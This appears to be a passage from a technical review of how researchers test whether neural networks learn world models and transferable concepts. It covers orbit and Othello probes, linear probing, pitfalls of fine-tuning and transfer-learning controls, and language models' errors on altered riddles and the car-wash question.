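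A network that relied only on position would score 1 and 0.5, because two positions receive the same random label half the time. A network that always answered 0 would score 1 and 0, and one that guessed at random would average 0.5 on both. The scores are therefore informative only together. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. If 0 corresponds to random guessing on the first score and to a constant answer on the second, the network in the example gets 0.5 on both rescaled scores.

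### Orbits without gravity

For the test on gravity, Vafa and colleagues trained a *transformer*, the type of network behind most current language models, with 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The training data consisted of ten million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of positions of up to ten planets and their star. On new systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean they accounted for all the variation in the true values. When the network predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

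In Newton's account, the state of such a system consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers trained 100 copies of the network on different simple functions of the state, using 100 examples each. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

Next, they trained the network to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives its size as

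F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, the network saw the true force at 1% of the points and predicted the rest poorly. For a larger set of 10,000 systems, the researchers ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. They ran it on five samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and only two of the five depended on distance at all. When they replaced the network with a simple method that had access to the true state, the search found Newton's law in all five samples.

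A formula search found unrelated formulas for five samples of the network's predictions, which suggests that the predictions follow no simple law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the results don't show that it switches between laws. All five samples were random draws from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function throughout. A formula search also returns its best attempt even when no formula fits well.

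The comparison method also had an advantage because it was given the planet's mass, m₁, which the network had almost no way to infer from the positions. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its orbit hardly depends on that mass when the star is far heavier. The researchers partly allowed for this advantage by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the training data. In the solar system test, they also scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass, but the network still did poorly. When they trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, the search again found a false law.

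### Positions on a line and boards in Othello

The other tests used two simpler worlds. In one, a counter moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions. The other is Othello, in which a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network to predict the next move. The networks' top predictions were always legal on the five-position line and at least 99% legal in Othello.

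The table gives the rescaled scores for the transformer and for a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. "Random start" means the network was trained on the small labelled datasets without first learning to predict moves.

| Network and task | Same state, random start | Same state, pretrained | Different state, random start | Different state, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
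| Recurrent, line | 0.346 | 0.574 | 0.749 | 0.803 |
| Transformer, line | 0.268 | 0.483 | 0.742 | 0.677 |
| Recurrent, Othello | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| Transformer, Othello | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |

These scores need to be compared with those of untrained networks. The pretrained transformer's 0.703 in Othello is not evidence that it had partly learned the board, because an untrained transformer did equally well. The recurrent network's results are more favourable. Its score fell from 0.990 to 0.797 after pretraining, but the fall matters little because the 0.990 came with a very low same-state score, as it would if the network were guessing at random.

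The Othello test also removes a shortcut. In randomly chosen games, two lists of moves that lead to the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by checking whether the lists contain the same moves. The test therefore uses 210 ten-move openings that all contain the same moves, which means this check can't tell their boards apart.

Networks may group boards by which moves are legal. For the pretrained transformer, the different-state score was 0.625 when two boards allowed different moves and 0.458 when they allowed the same ones. All five types of network showed this pattern in both worlds. A network trained to draw the board often put discs in the wrong places but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. This makes sense after training on moves alone, because a network can predict legal moves perfectly without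 distinguishing between boards that allow the same ones.

Pretraining still greatly improved the networks' performance on other tasks that depend on the board. In one task, identifying which player has more discs, the transformer scored 75.4% from a random start and 95.6% after pretraining. All five types of network improved on this task and on two similar ones. Vafa and colleagues emphasise that networks with better scores on the inductive bias probe also tended to do better on these tasks, but the transformer gained 20 points even though its probe scores were no better than those of its untrained version.

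The random labels may explain the difference. Which player has more discs depends on the board in a regular way, so a network that represents each square can use that information. With random labels, two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to have different labels as any other two. A network that represented every square correctly might still make similar predictions for them because the boards are similar, which would lower its different-state score. The same-state score avoids this problem because a network that relied only on the board would make the same predictions for any two routes to the same board. The transformer's 0.703 on that score is therefore stronger evidence that it doesn't rely only on the board.

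### Reading the board from inside the network

Earlier research had found a representation of the Othello board inside a network. The main tool was the *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from a weighted sum of the network's activations (the outputs of its units). The tester trains the probe but leaves the network unchanged. Lovering and Pavlick's detectors for layout and shape worked similarly.

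Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called OthelloGPT on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. As Garg (2026) recounts in *How High Is 0.6?*, linear probes identified whether a square was black, white or empty with 76 to 79% accuracy, and more complex, nonlinear probes reached 88 to 98%. The nonlinear result is harder to interpret because a powerful probe might itself work out the board from traces of the moves.

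Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes do much better if they classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so a network that uses these relative labels can treat every turn alike. A researcher who had tried only black and white could have concluded that the network had no clear representation of the board.

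A high score can still be misleading if the input gives the answer away. Garg therefore compares each probe with a *floor*, the accuracy possible from simple facts about the input. For Othello, the richest set of facts records who played on each square and how long ago, but ignores the flipping of discs. This already gives about 80% accuracy. Garg then measures how much of the remaining gap the probe closes:

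U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is 100% because the moves completely determine the board. The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, below the floor. With the relative labels, it scored 99% and closed 92% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling, so OthelloGPT must do much of the computation needed to track flipped discs.

Other well-known probing results do worse by this standard. One study used linear probes to read a user's age group from a language model's activity with 98% accuracy, as evidence that the model forms a picture of the user. Garg got the same accuracy from the wording of the conversations, without any language model. The conversations were artificial and their writers had made age obvious on purpose, so the probe could not establish that the model forms such a picture, though it may still do so.

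A probe also can't show that a network uses what the probe finds, but editing experiments provide evidence of this for OthelloGPT. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that changed the network's activations so that a probe would read a slightly different board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual interpretation that the network first updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves.

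A network can represent the current state of the world accurately and still fail to predict how that state will change. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show this with a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They gave a planning program a perfect record of the cart's state but added errors to its predictions of what would happen next. The program performed worse as the errors grew, even though probes could still read the state perfectly.

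### How both findings can hold

The results of the editing experiments and the inductive bias probe seem to conflict on whether networks trained on Othello use a representation of the board, because the two methods test different uses of it. Editing shows that OthelloGPT relies on this representation to predict legal moves, the task it was trained on. The inductive bias probe tests what a network relies on when it learns a new task from about 100 examples.

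Suppose a network represents both the board and the last few moves perfectly, so that a linear probe would read the board with 100% accuracy. If a rule about recent moves fits 100 randomly labelled games as well as a rule about boards does, fine-tuning may still teach the network either rule, or a mixture. The network can then make different predictions for two move sequences that lead to the same board. This is the same problem as in the example of the red squares and blue circles, except that the features come from inside the network.

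The training games also matter. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an earlier study, also led by Vafa, that compared OthelloGPT networks trained on randomly played games with others trained on real championship games. A championship network could predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Expert players repeat a small set of good openings, so a network can predict many of their moves by learning which moves usually follow which. Random games rarely repeat, so tracking the board is more useful.

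Cao and colleagues also tested how well a network trained on random games follows the rules. It had learned them well, though not perfectly. The total probability it gave to illegal moves stayed low but rose during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58.

The Othello results are good evidence that a network can learn the state of the board from moves alone and use it to choose moves. They are much weaker evidence that it will rely on the board in any new task, and the same-state scores are evidence against this for the networks Vafa and colleagues tested.

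### Can a transformer learn forces from orbits?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 small intervals and made each interval a separate token. The network starts with an unrelated list of random numbers for each token, so the lists for two neighbouring intervals are no more alike than the lists for two intervals at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which intervals are close together.

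Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that it had learned only roughly which coordinates its tokens represent. A linear probe could recover the coordinates from the numbers representing the tokens with an R² of 0.86. When they plotted the recovered positions for a circular orbit, they got four blurred clouds instead of a circle. A network that can't locate a planet precisely will struggle to calculate its distance from the star, and therefore the force on it.

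Finer intervals make this problem worse. In experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues fitted the error of the recovered coordinates with the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of intervals and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of intervals multiplies the error by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by only about 2.2. The formula comes from small experiments, and the benefit of more data slowed down at larger scales.

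The first change was to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which makes nearby positions similar from the start. But this caused small errors to build up as the network predicted one position after another, and simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to cope with its own errors. With both changes, it predicted orbits better than the best version that used tokens.

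The network still did not calculate forces precisely. With 100 past positions available, linear probes read the dimensions and orientation of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. The network seemed to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. The third change limited the network to the last two positions, which raised the R² for force to about 0.999 and lowered it for the ellipse to about 0.9.

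Two positions are enough because Newton's law determines how an orbit bends at each moment. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r_next ≈ 2·r_now − r_previous − (Δt)²·GM·r_now / |r_now|³

where M is the mass of the star. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. A network that sees only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit, so it has to supply the last term in some form.

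Liu and colleagues tested a simpler version of the original problem. They set GM, the gravitational constant times the star's mass, to 1 in every system, so the pull depended only on the planet's current position. In the original data, the star's mass varied between 0.5 and 5 times that of the sun. A network then needs at least three positions to work out how strongly the star pulls the planet, because two give the planet's speed but not how its motion changes. Limiting the network to two positions therefore would not work for the original problem without further changes.

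The published summary of *From Kepler to Newton* says that such assumptions require little knowledge of the law to be discovered. This is fair for the first two changes, but the choice of exactly two positions came from knowing the form of Newton's equation. The network that saw 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately over long periods, so ordinary training for accuracy would have favoured Kepler's approach.

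Liu and colleagues have a good explanation of why the original network was imprecise, but they tested their own networks with linear probes rather than the inductive bias probe. It is therefore still unclear whether the network with a precise representation of force would use that representation to learn a new task from a few examples, which is what Vafa and colleagues set out to measure.

### Does fine-tuning erase what it is meant to measure?

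In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object to testing a network by fine-tuning it. They repeated the orbit experiment and first used a linear probe to predict the force from the unchanged network. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces in 50 new sets of orbits. When they fine-tuned the whole network instead, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe applied directly to the positions reached 0.45, so the network's processing had made the force easier to recover.

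Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most. Speed and distance became harder to read from them, but mass did not. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This is plausible for the test on our solar system, which has only one star. It doesn't explain the five false formulas, because according to Vafa and colleagues, those came from a network fine-tuned on thousands of systems with stars of different masses.

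The unchanged network also represented force imprecisely, with the probe's predictions off by 24.5% on average. Internò and colleagues searched for a formula to fit those predictions and found a 1/r² term plus a remainder that is not in Newton's law. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the original network had only a rough map of space. The original network may well have contained an approximate version of the force that fine-tuning on a few examples did not use or partly destroyed.

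Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. In simulations of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn the physics. A linear probe for energy was off by about 140%, but the error fell to 18% after fine-tuning because the network had learned during fine-tuning. Comparing the result with that of an untrained network, as Vafa and colleagues did for Othello, can expose this kind of false success, but not cases where fine-tuning destroys something the network had learned. Detecting those also requires probing the network before and after fine-tuning.

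## When do transfer results mislead?

A transfer test can give a false positive when training on one task speeds up learning on a later one, even though the network learned no concept that the two share. It can give a false negative when the network did learn the shared concept but does no better, or does worse, on the later task. Researchers have produced both errors in experiments simple enough for them to trace the cause.

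### Learning from random labels

If the photographs in a collection have random labels, no rule connects the pictures to the labels, so a network can only memorise them. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that ordinary image networks can do this perfectly.

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained an image network on 20,000 randomly labelled pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained it on 25,000 other pictures with the correct labels. It learned these faster than a network with random starting weights, even though the random labels contained no information about the classes. Its final accuracy on new pictures was lower than that network's.

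Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, trained a network to memorise one set of random labels and then another, and measured how much the first task sped up the second. They timed the second task by the midpoint of its learning curve. After a warm-up of about five epochs (passes through the training data), each further epoch on the first set saved about one epoch on the second. If the second set took 40 epochs from a random start, 25 epochs of training on the first set would cut this to about 20, a transfer ratio of 0.5.

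Training on pictures of coloured static helped too. For a while, each epoch on static saved more than one epoch on the photographs. Some of the benefit remained when Yu and Guth replaced the static with new static after every epoch, so that the network never scored above chance on it. But when they kept the same photographs and changed the random labels after every epoch, the network later learned more slowly than one with random starting weights.

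Pretraining can improve results on a second task even when the two tasks use different kinds of input. In *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026), networks pretrained on text and then trained on randomly labelled photographs got 93.9% of the training labels right, compared with 34.2% for networks without the pretraining. Because the labels were random, the networks couldn't have worked them out from anything they had learned about language.

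### Why meaningless training helps

One cause of misleading transfer results is the size of the weights. In Yu and Guth's network, memorising random labels made the last layer's weights 23.7 times as large, while the weights of the convolutional layers before it grew by 14%. Training passes each correction back through the last layer's weights, so larger weights there produce larger changes in the earlier layers. When Yu and Guth kept only the trained last layer and reset the rest, the network still learned the new labels faster, but this advantage disappeared when they also shrank that layer's weights to their original size.

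Maennel and colleagues had rescaled all their networks in this way, so size can't explain their result. They attribute much of it to alignment between the weights and the inputs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so the sum of two neighbours, x₁ + x₂, varies a lot from picture to picture, while the difference, x₁ − x₂, varies little. Random starting weights favour neither direction, but training changes them by different amounts along the two, whatever the labels are. For inputs that follow a bell curve, they proved that the main directions of variation in the first layer's weights come to match those in the inputs.

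They then calculated starting weights for three layers from the photographs alone, without labels. After 100 steps of training on the real task, a network with these weights got 41% of its training pictures right, compared with 31% for one with ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps, the figures were 68% and 58%. This improvement looks just like positive transfer, even though the network had never learned an earlier task.

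Alignment can't be the whole explanation, because static varies equally in every direction and so has no dominant direction for the weights to align with. Yu and Guth could attribute only part of the remaining benefit to the directions in which the weights vary.

A good control is to train a second network on the same inputs with random labels. Suppose a later task takes 40 epochs from a random start, 10 after the earlier task and 25 after training with the random labels. The earlier task saved 30 epochs, but 15 of them could be saved without learning any concept. In the Game of Hidden Rules, networks with the position encoding sometimes learned a rule slightly faster after an unrelated one, though their transfer was erratic in general. Mathew and colleagues suspect a similar effect there, and suggest that the rules shared statistics about positions or happened to pose similar optimisation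 problems.

### Shuffled pictures and shuffled brackets

Networks pretrained on real labels get this kind of help in addition to any help from concepts. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tried to separate the two. They cut photographs, clip art and quick drawings into square blocks, shuffled the blocks within each picture, and trained networks pretrained on ImageNet further on the shuffled pictures. In the extreme case, each block was a single pixel, which left the colours of the picture but no outlines or textures.

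As the blocks got smaller, the pretrained networks' advantage in accuracy shrank for photographs and clip art, which suggests that it came from recognising visual features. It did not shrink for quick drawings. The pretrained networks' learning speed also stayed fairly stable as the blocks got smaller, while networks with random starting weights slowed down sharply, so the advantage in speed was greatest with the smallest blocks, which left the least to recognise.

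During pretraining on ImageNet, the speed benefit began to level off after about ten epochs, but accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about epoch 60.

Shuffling can also rule out simple explanations for transfer. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave small language models a list of 30 key-value pairs and asked for the value paired with one of the keys. Models pretrained on balanced brackets got 98% right, compared with 10% without the pretraining. When they shuffled the bracket sequences, which kept the symbols but destroyed the nesting, the benefit disappeared. Accuracy also fell sharply when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which kept the weights' sizes but destroyed their arrangement.

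These controls rule out larger weights and familiarity with the symbols as explanations, but they don't show that the models had a concept of nesting. Matching a bracket and finding the value for a key both require looking back to an earlier symbol, and the mechanism for doing this may be all that carried over. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) includes a narrower control for a related task, in which a model tracks a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. The control replaces the stack with a queue, where the first item added is the first removed. If both tasks help equally, the order of removal can't be what carried over.

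### Worse results on the same task

Final accuracy is less likely than learning speed to give false positives, but it can give false negatives. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on half of a collection of pictures and then on the whole collection. Both stages had the same classes and the same kind of pictures, so everything the networks learned about the classes in the first stage still applied in the second. Yet these networks did worse on new pictures than networks trained on the whole collection from random weights.

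With one standard image network and training method, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.4% after the two stages and 78.0% from a random start. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy was 35.0% after the two stages and 41.4% from a random start. On photographs of house numbers, the two accuracies were almost equal. A few epochs on the first half of the data were enough to cause part of the gap. Ash and Adams found settings that removed the gap, but training then took about as long as from a random start, and the final weights had little in common with those from the first stage.

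They also found a simple remedy, which is to shrink every weight w and add a little random noise before the second stage:

w_new = λ · w_old + noise, with λ between 0 and 1

Suppose a network has L layers and no constant terms, and each unit outputs its weighted sum or 0, whichever is larger. Multiplying all its weights by a positive number λ then multiplies its outputs by λ^L. With three layers and λ = 0.5, each output becomes one eighth as large, but their order stays the same, so the network classifies every picture as before. Adding noise to the weights may change a few answers. Networks whose weights were shrunk and given noise learned the full collection faster than networks with random starting weights, and without the loss of accuracy.

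The harm came from the state of the weights, including their size, but a tester who compared final scores without this treatment might have concluded that the first stage had taught the networks nothing useful. Ash and Adams found that unfamiliar pictures changed the weights of untreated networks much more than familiar ones did. Shrinking the weights reduced this imbalance. A tester could detect the problem by including a control in which networks continue with the same task, as in the Game of Hidden Rules.

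### Losing the ability to learn

Earlier training can also leave a network less able to learn anything new, an effect called *loss of plasticity*. Maennel and colleagues found a case of this in experiments with random labels. When they changed the scale of the starting weights and the number of random classes, earlier training slowed later learning instead of speeding it up.

Many units in the later layers had stopped responding to any picture. A unit in these networks outputs 0 whenever its weighted sum is negative. If the sum is negative for every picture, the unit has no effect on the network's answers, and ordinary training does not change its incoming weights because small changes to them would leave the output at 0. It can recover only if changes in earlier layers make its sum positive again. In the slowed networks, activity dropped just after the switch to the new task, and some of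 the loss in the later layers was permanent.

The early layers may already have been well prepared for the new task. Widening the network reduced the harm, which is consistent with a shortage of working units. A tester who finds negative transfer can count the silent units or repeat the test with a wider network before concluding that two concepts conflict.

Jiang and colleagues found another way one part of a network can mask what another part has learned. They pretrained models to copy sequences, then trained them to find values by their keys. When they kept the pretrained attention layers and reset the rest, accuracy was 80 percentage points higher than when they kept the whole model. Testing only the whole model would not have revealed most of what the attention layers could contribute.

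How a network stores a rule can also affect transfer results. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks learned to add numbers as on a clock with 31 hours. Different learning rules led some networks to concentrate the solution in a few units and others to spread it over many. The researchers then used the same ordinary learning rule to train both kinds to subtract. The concentrated networks took about 580 epochs to reach 90% accuracy, and the others took about 1,496. Both kinds had already learned addition, so the difference in speed is not evidence that one understood it better.

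Changing the learning rule in the later task also changed the times, to 1,000 and 1,856 epochs, but not their order. For the hand-built network that computes 2x + 2, it changed the order too. For two of the study's targets, the concentrated networks had no advantage over the other pretrained networks, though every pretrained network learned these targets 2.3 to 6.6 times faster than a network with random starting weights. A tester should therefore try more than one later task and more than one learning rule.

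### Missing features

A later task usually requires more than the concept under test, and the network may lack something else the task requires. *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* (Yang, Zhang and Bottou, 2025) shows that this can happen even when the pretraining data included the later task.

Their example has two features, a and b. The answer is "yes" for the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and "no" for (0, 1) and (0, −1). A network that has to separate the answers with one straight line must get at least one point wrong, and it makes the fewest errors when that point is the rarest. If the rarest point is (0, −1), the network can get the other three right by answering "no" only when b is 1. This rule doesn't use a, and since training tends to favour solutions with few features, the network may never learn a.

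Now suppose the later task uses cases already in the mixture, half of them at (1, 0) and a quarter at each of the two "no" points. A network that learned a could classify every case correctly. If it learned only b, the "yes" cases are at 0 and the "no" cases are at 1 and −1. No single cut-off separates these, so a new final layer can get at most 75% right.

Yang and colleagues also discuss results from real networks, including a study in which researchers pretrained networks on pictures with a misleading cue that was 99% correlated with the label. The researchers then retrained the final layer on balanced pictures, which lacked that correlation. These networks scored 94% on one set of pictures and 81% on another, while networks trained directly on the balanced pictures scored 97% and 90%.

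Chance can determine which features a network lacks. Another study combined the features of four networks that had learned ImageNet from different random starts. With a new final layer, the combination correctly classified 46.6% of photographs of plants and animals, compared with 37.3% for a single network of the same total size. On ImageNet, the combination scored 78.2% and the single network 77.6%. A single network can therefore do well on the task it was trained on and still lack features that another run of the same training would have produced.

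Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning has the same limitation as retraining the final layer. They assume that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, which is reasonable when there are few new examples. With more data, a network can learn the missing features, but this takes extra training unrelated to the concept. Testing several networks with different random starts shows how much of a failure is due to chance.

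### Problems with large language models

With a small network, the tester chooses all the training data and can make sure the later task is new. A large language model's training data may already include the task, the answers and a paper explaining the test, a problem researchers call *contamination*. An and colleagues used T5 and GPT-2, whose training data was collected before the English sentences in task B were published in 2020. A current model's training data could include both those sentences and An and colleagues' account of what they were testing.

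Contamination can hide real transfer or make it appear where there is none. If a model already scores 90% on task B, training on task A can add at most ten points, so real transfer may not be visible. A model might also know B's rule from pretraining but not use it until it learns what kind of answer the tester wants. Training on A could then raise its score on B just by showing it the format. A contrast task with the opposite rule may not reveal this. It shows the same format, but it might not raise the score on B because it also trains the model against a rule it already knows. A better control is to generate new rules at random after the model's training has ended and test the model on them before any further training.

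Even when the test rules are left out of training, it may be unclear what was new to the model. *Witness* (2026) trained language models on games with hidden rules and found that they improved on games whose rules were not part of that training. This is good evidence of transfer beyond the training games, but similar rules may have appeared in the models' earlier training text. The models may also have become better at playing in general. They had at most 300 actions per level, so a model that learned to explore efficiently would do better under almost any rule. Training other copies of the models on games with arbitrary rules would help measure how much of the improvement came from better general play.

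Fine-tuning the model may not be possible either. Developers often keep the weights of their strongest models private, and Morrison and colleagues note that their method might need too much data to be practical for the largest language models. A proper baseline is even harder to run because it would require training the whole model again from random weights.

Testers often put examples in the prompt instead of training on them, but learning from a prompt is a different process. The weights stay the same, and the model still has the examples in its input when it answers. A few examples may only indicate which familiar task the tester wants. The model can also continue a repeated pattern with a copying circuit, or reuse pieces of the earlier task's examples directly. A network with random weights learns nothing useful from a prompt, so there is no equivalent of the baseline run. Comparing prompts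 with examples from task A, from a contrast task and from neither is still useful, but it tests how the model uses the text in its prompt and gives little evidence about what an earlier round of training changed in the weights.

### Controls in the earlier studies

An and colleagues' experiment is best protected against false positives. The contrast task differed from task A only in its output grammar, so larger weights or alignment with the inputs should have helped about equally after either task. They also averaged six results, using three sets of words for task A and two random starts for each set.

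In the Game of Hidden Rules, training on unrelated rules or continuing to train on the same rule gave much of the same benefit as training on related rules, but chance is a bigger problem. When Mathew and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same rule, a third of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference with five runs, and a sixth did with fifteen.

Morrison and colleagues' pairs of later tasks also control for anything that speeds up all learning equally. Huang and colleagues' experiment with shapes in a grid had no contrast task, so larger weights might account for some of the faster learning.

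| Error | Cause | Control | Earlier studies with this control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help without the concept | Larger or better-scaled weights | Rescale the weights, or improve the baseline's starting weights | Stern and colleagues |
| Help without the concept | Alignment with inputs, or low-level features | Contrast task with the same inputs | An and colleagues; Mathew and colleagues (unrelated rules) |
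| Harm despite the concept | Weights in a poor state for further learning | Continue training on the same task | Yosinski and colleagues; Mathew and colleagues |
| No help despite the concept | Other layers hide the useful ones | Transfer parts of the network separately | Yosinski and colleagues; Fittschen and colleagues |
| No help despite the concept | Missing features, or an unlucky start | Repeat with several random starts | An and colleagues; Mathew and colleagues; Morrison and colleagues |
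| Either | Later task already in the training data | Train from random weights, or invent new rules | Mathew and colleagues; Morrison and colleagues |

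## Do language models fail when a familiar task is changed?

Retraining a large language model is often impractical, so researchers often keep its weights fixed and change a familiar question to see whether its answer changes. In such a surface-change test, the correct answer stays the same if only the form of the question has changed, but it changes if the tester has altered the one detail that matters.

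A question that spread on social media in February 2026 shows why testers need both kinds of change. It asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. But Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model may say "drive" only because it favours driving in such questions. Asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card would reveal this. The table adds a reworded question and compares three invented models.

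| Question | Right answer | Model that considers the purpose | Model that always says "drive" | Model that knows only the familiar wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the car, 50 m away | Drive | Drive | Drive | Drive |
| The same question in new words | Drive | Drive | Drive | Walk |
| Buy a gift card, 50 m away | Walk | Walk | Drive | Walk |

The reworded question can't expose the model that always says "drive", and the gift card can't expose the one that depends on familiar wording.

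### Word overlap and school arithmetic

HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "The lawyer thanked the judge", although both use the same words. Word overlap is one of three shortcuts that HANS targets, according to *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025). *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT-base, a 2018 language model, scored 85% on an ordinary test of the same skill but only about 10% on problems where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. Guessing would give 50%. GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024, changes the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems. Models scored lower on the changed problems, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of weak reasoning. *The Importance of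 Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a statistically significant effect for only eight. The changed problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained some or all of the drop in several cases.

### Riddles without the trick

For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes after Sunday.

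The researchers asked nine models each of the 60 questions ten times, requesting one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. They also asked 100 adults six of the questions each. The table shows accuracy when any logically valid answer counts as correct.

| | Genuine riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
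| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

In 90.8% of their errors on the altered questions, the models had looked for a trick that wasn't there.

Fascendini and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the riddles by giving them the first 40% of each one and asking them to continue it word for word. The more closely a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly. This is good evidence that stored answers cause many of the errors, but a model that has memorised a riddle can still get the altered version right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini answered 86% of the altered questions correctly.

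The comparison between humans and models is uneven, because the models had memorised many answers that could mislead them and hardly any of the participants had. Participants already knew the riddle in only 8 of 600 trials, and the researchers excluded those. People who had memorised the riddles would be a fairer comparison.

### Walking to the car wash

All four chat assistants in the original social media post recommended walking to the car wash. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly every time. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the errors to "salience bias", in which the stated distance influences the answer more than the unstated need to bring the car. *BrainBench* (2026) reports average accuracy of 40% on questions of this type.

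Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of questions to test such hidden requirements in both directions. The questions in each pair differ by a few words at most. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" can replace an object too heavy to carry with one a person can carry. Before testing any models, they had five people judge each question, and they kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the right action for each question.

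Let p_A be how often a model chooses the action that the requirement calls for (such as driving) when the requirement applies, and p_R how often it chooses the same action when the requirement is absent. Its selectivity is then

S = p_A − p_R

A perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1, and a model that always answers "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0. The table shows four of the ten models.

| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
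| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on p_A alone but fourth on selectivity. All ten models applied absent requirements more often than they missed real ones. The human figure somewhat overstates human performance, because the researchers used the same people's ratings to choose the questions.

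Models did worst when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question. They chose the right action 73% of the time in these cases, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of requirement. On average, models answered "drive" only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models whose output probabilities they could read directly. They calculated

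s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

which is positive when the model favours walking. If the need for the car settled the matter, s would be negative at every distance. Instead, it fell with distance in much the same way as for a trip to a coffee shop, only from a lower starting point. Six of the seven models favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away (s = 0.9). Needing the car lowered s by about 2.5 on average, which was enough to make it negative. A model with a stronger preference for walking could have given the same weight to the car and still answered wrongly. These models had to answer at once, however, and might have done better with a chance to reason first.

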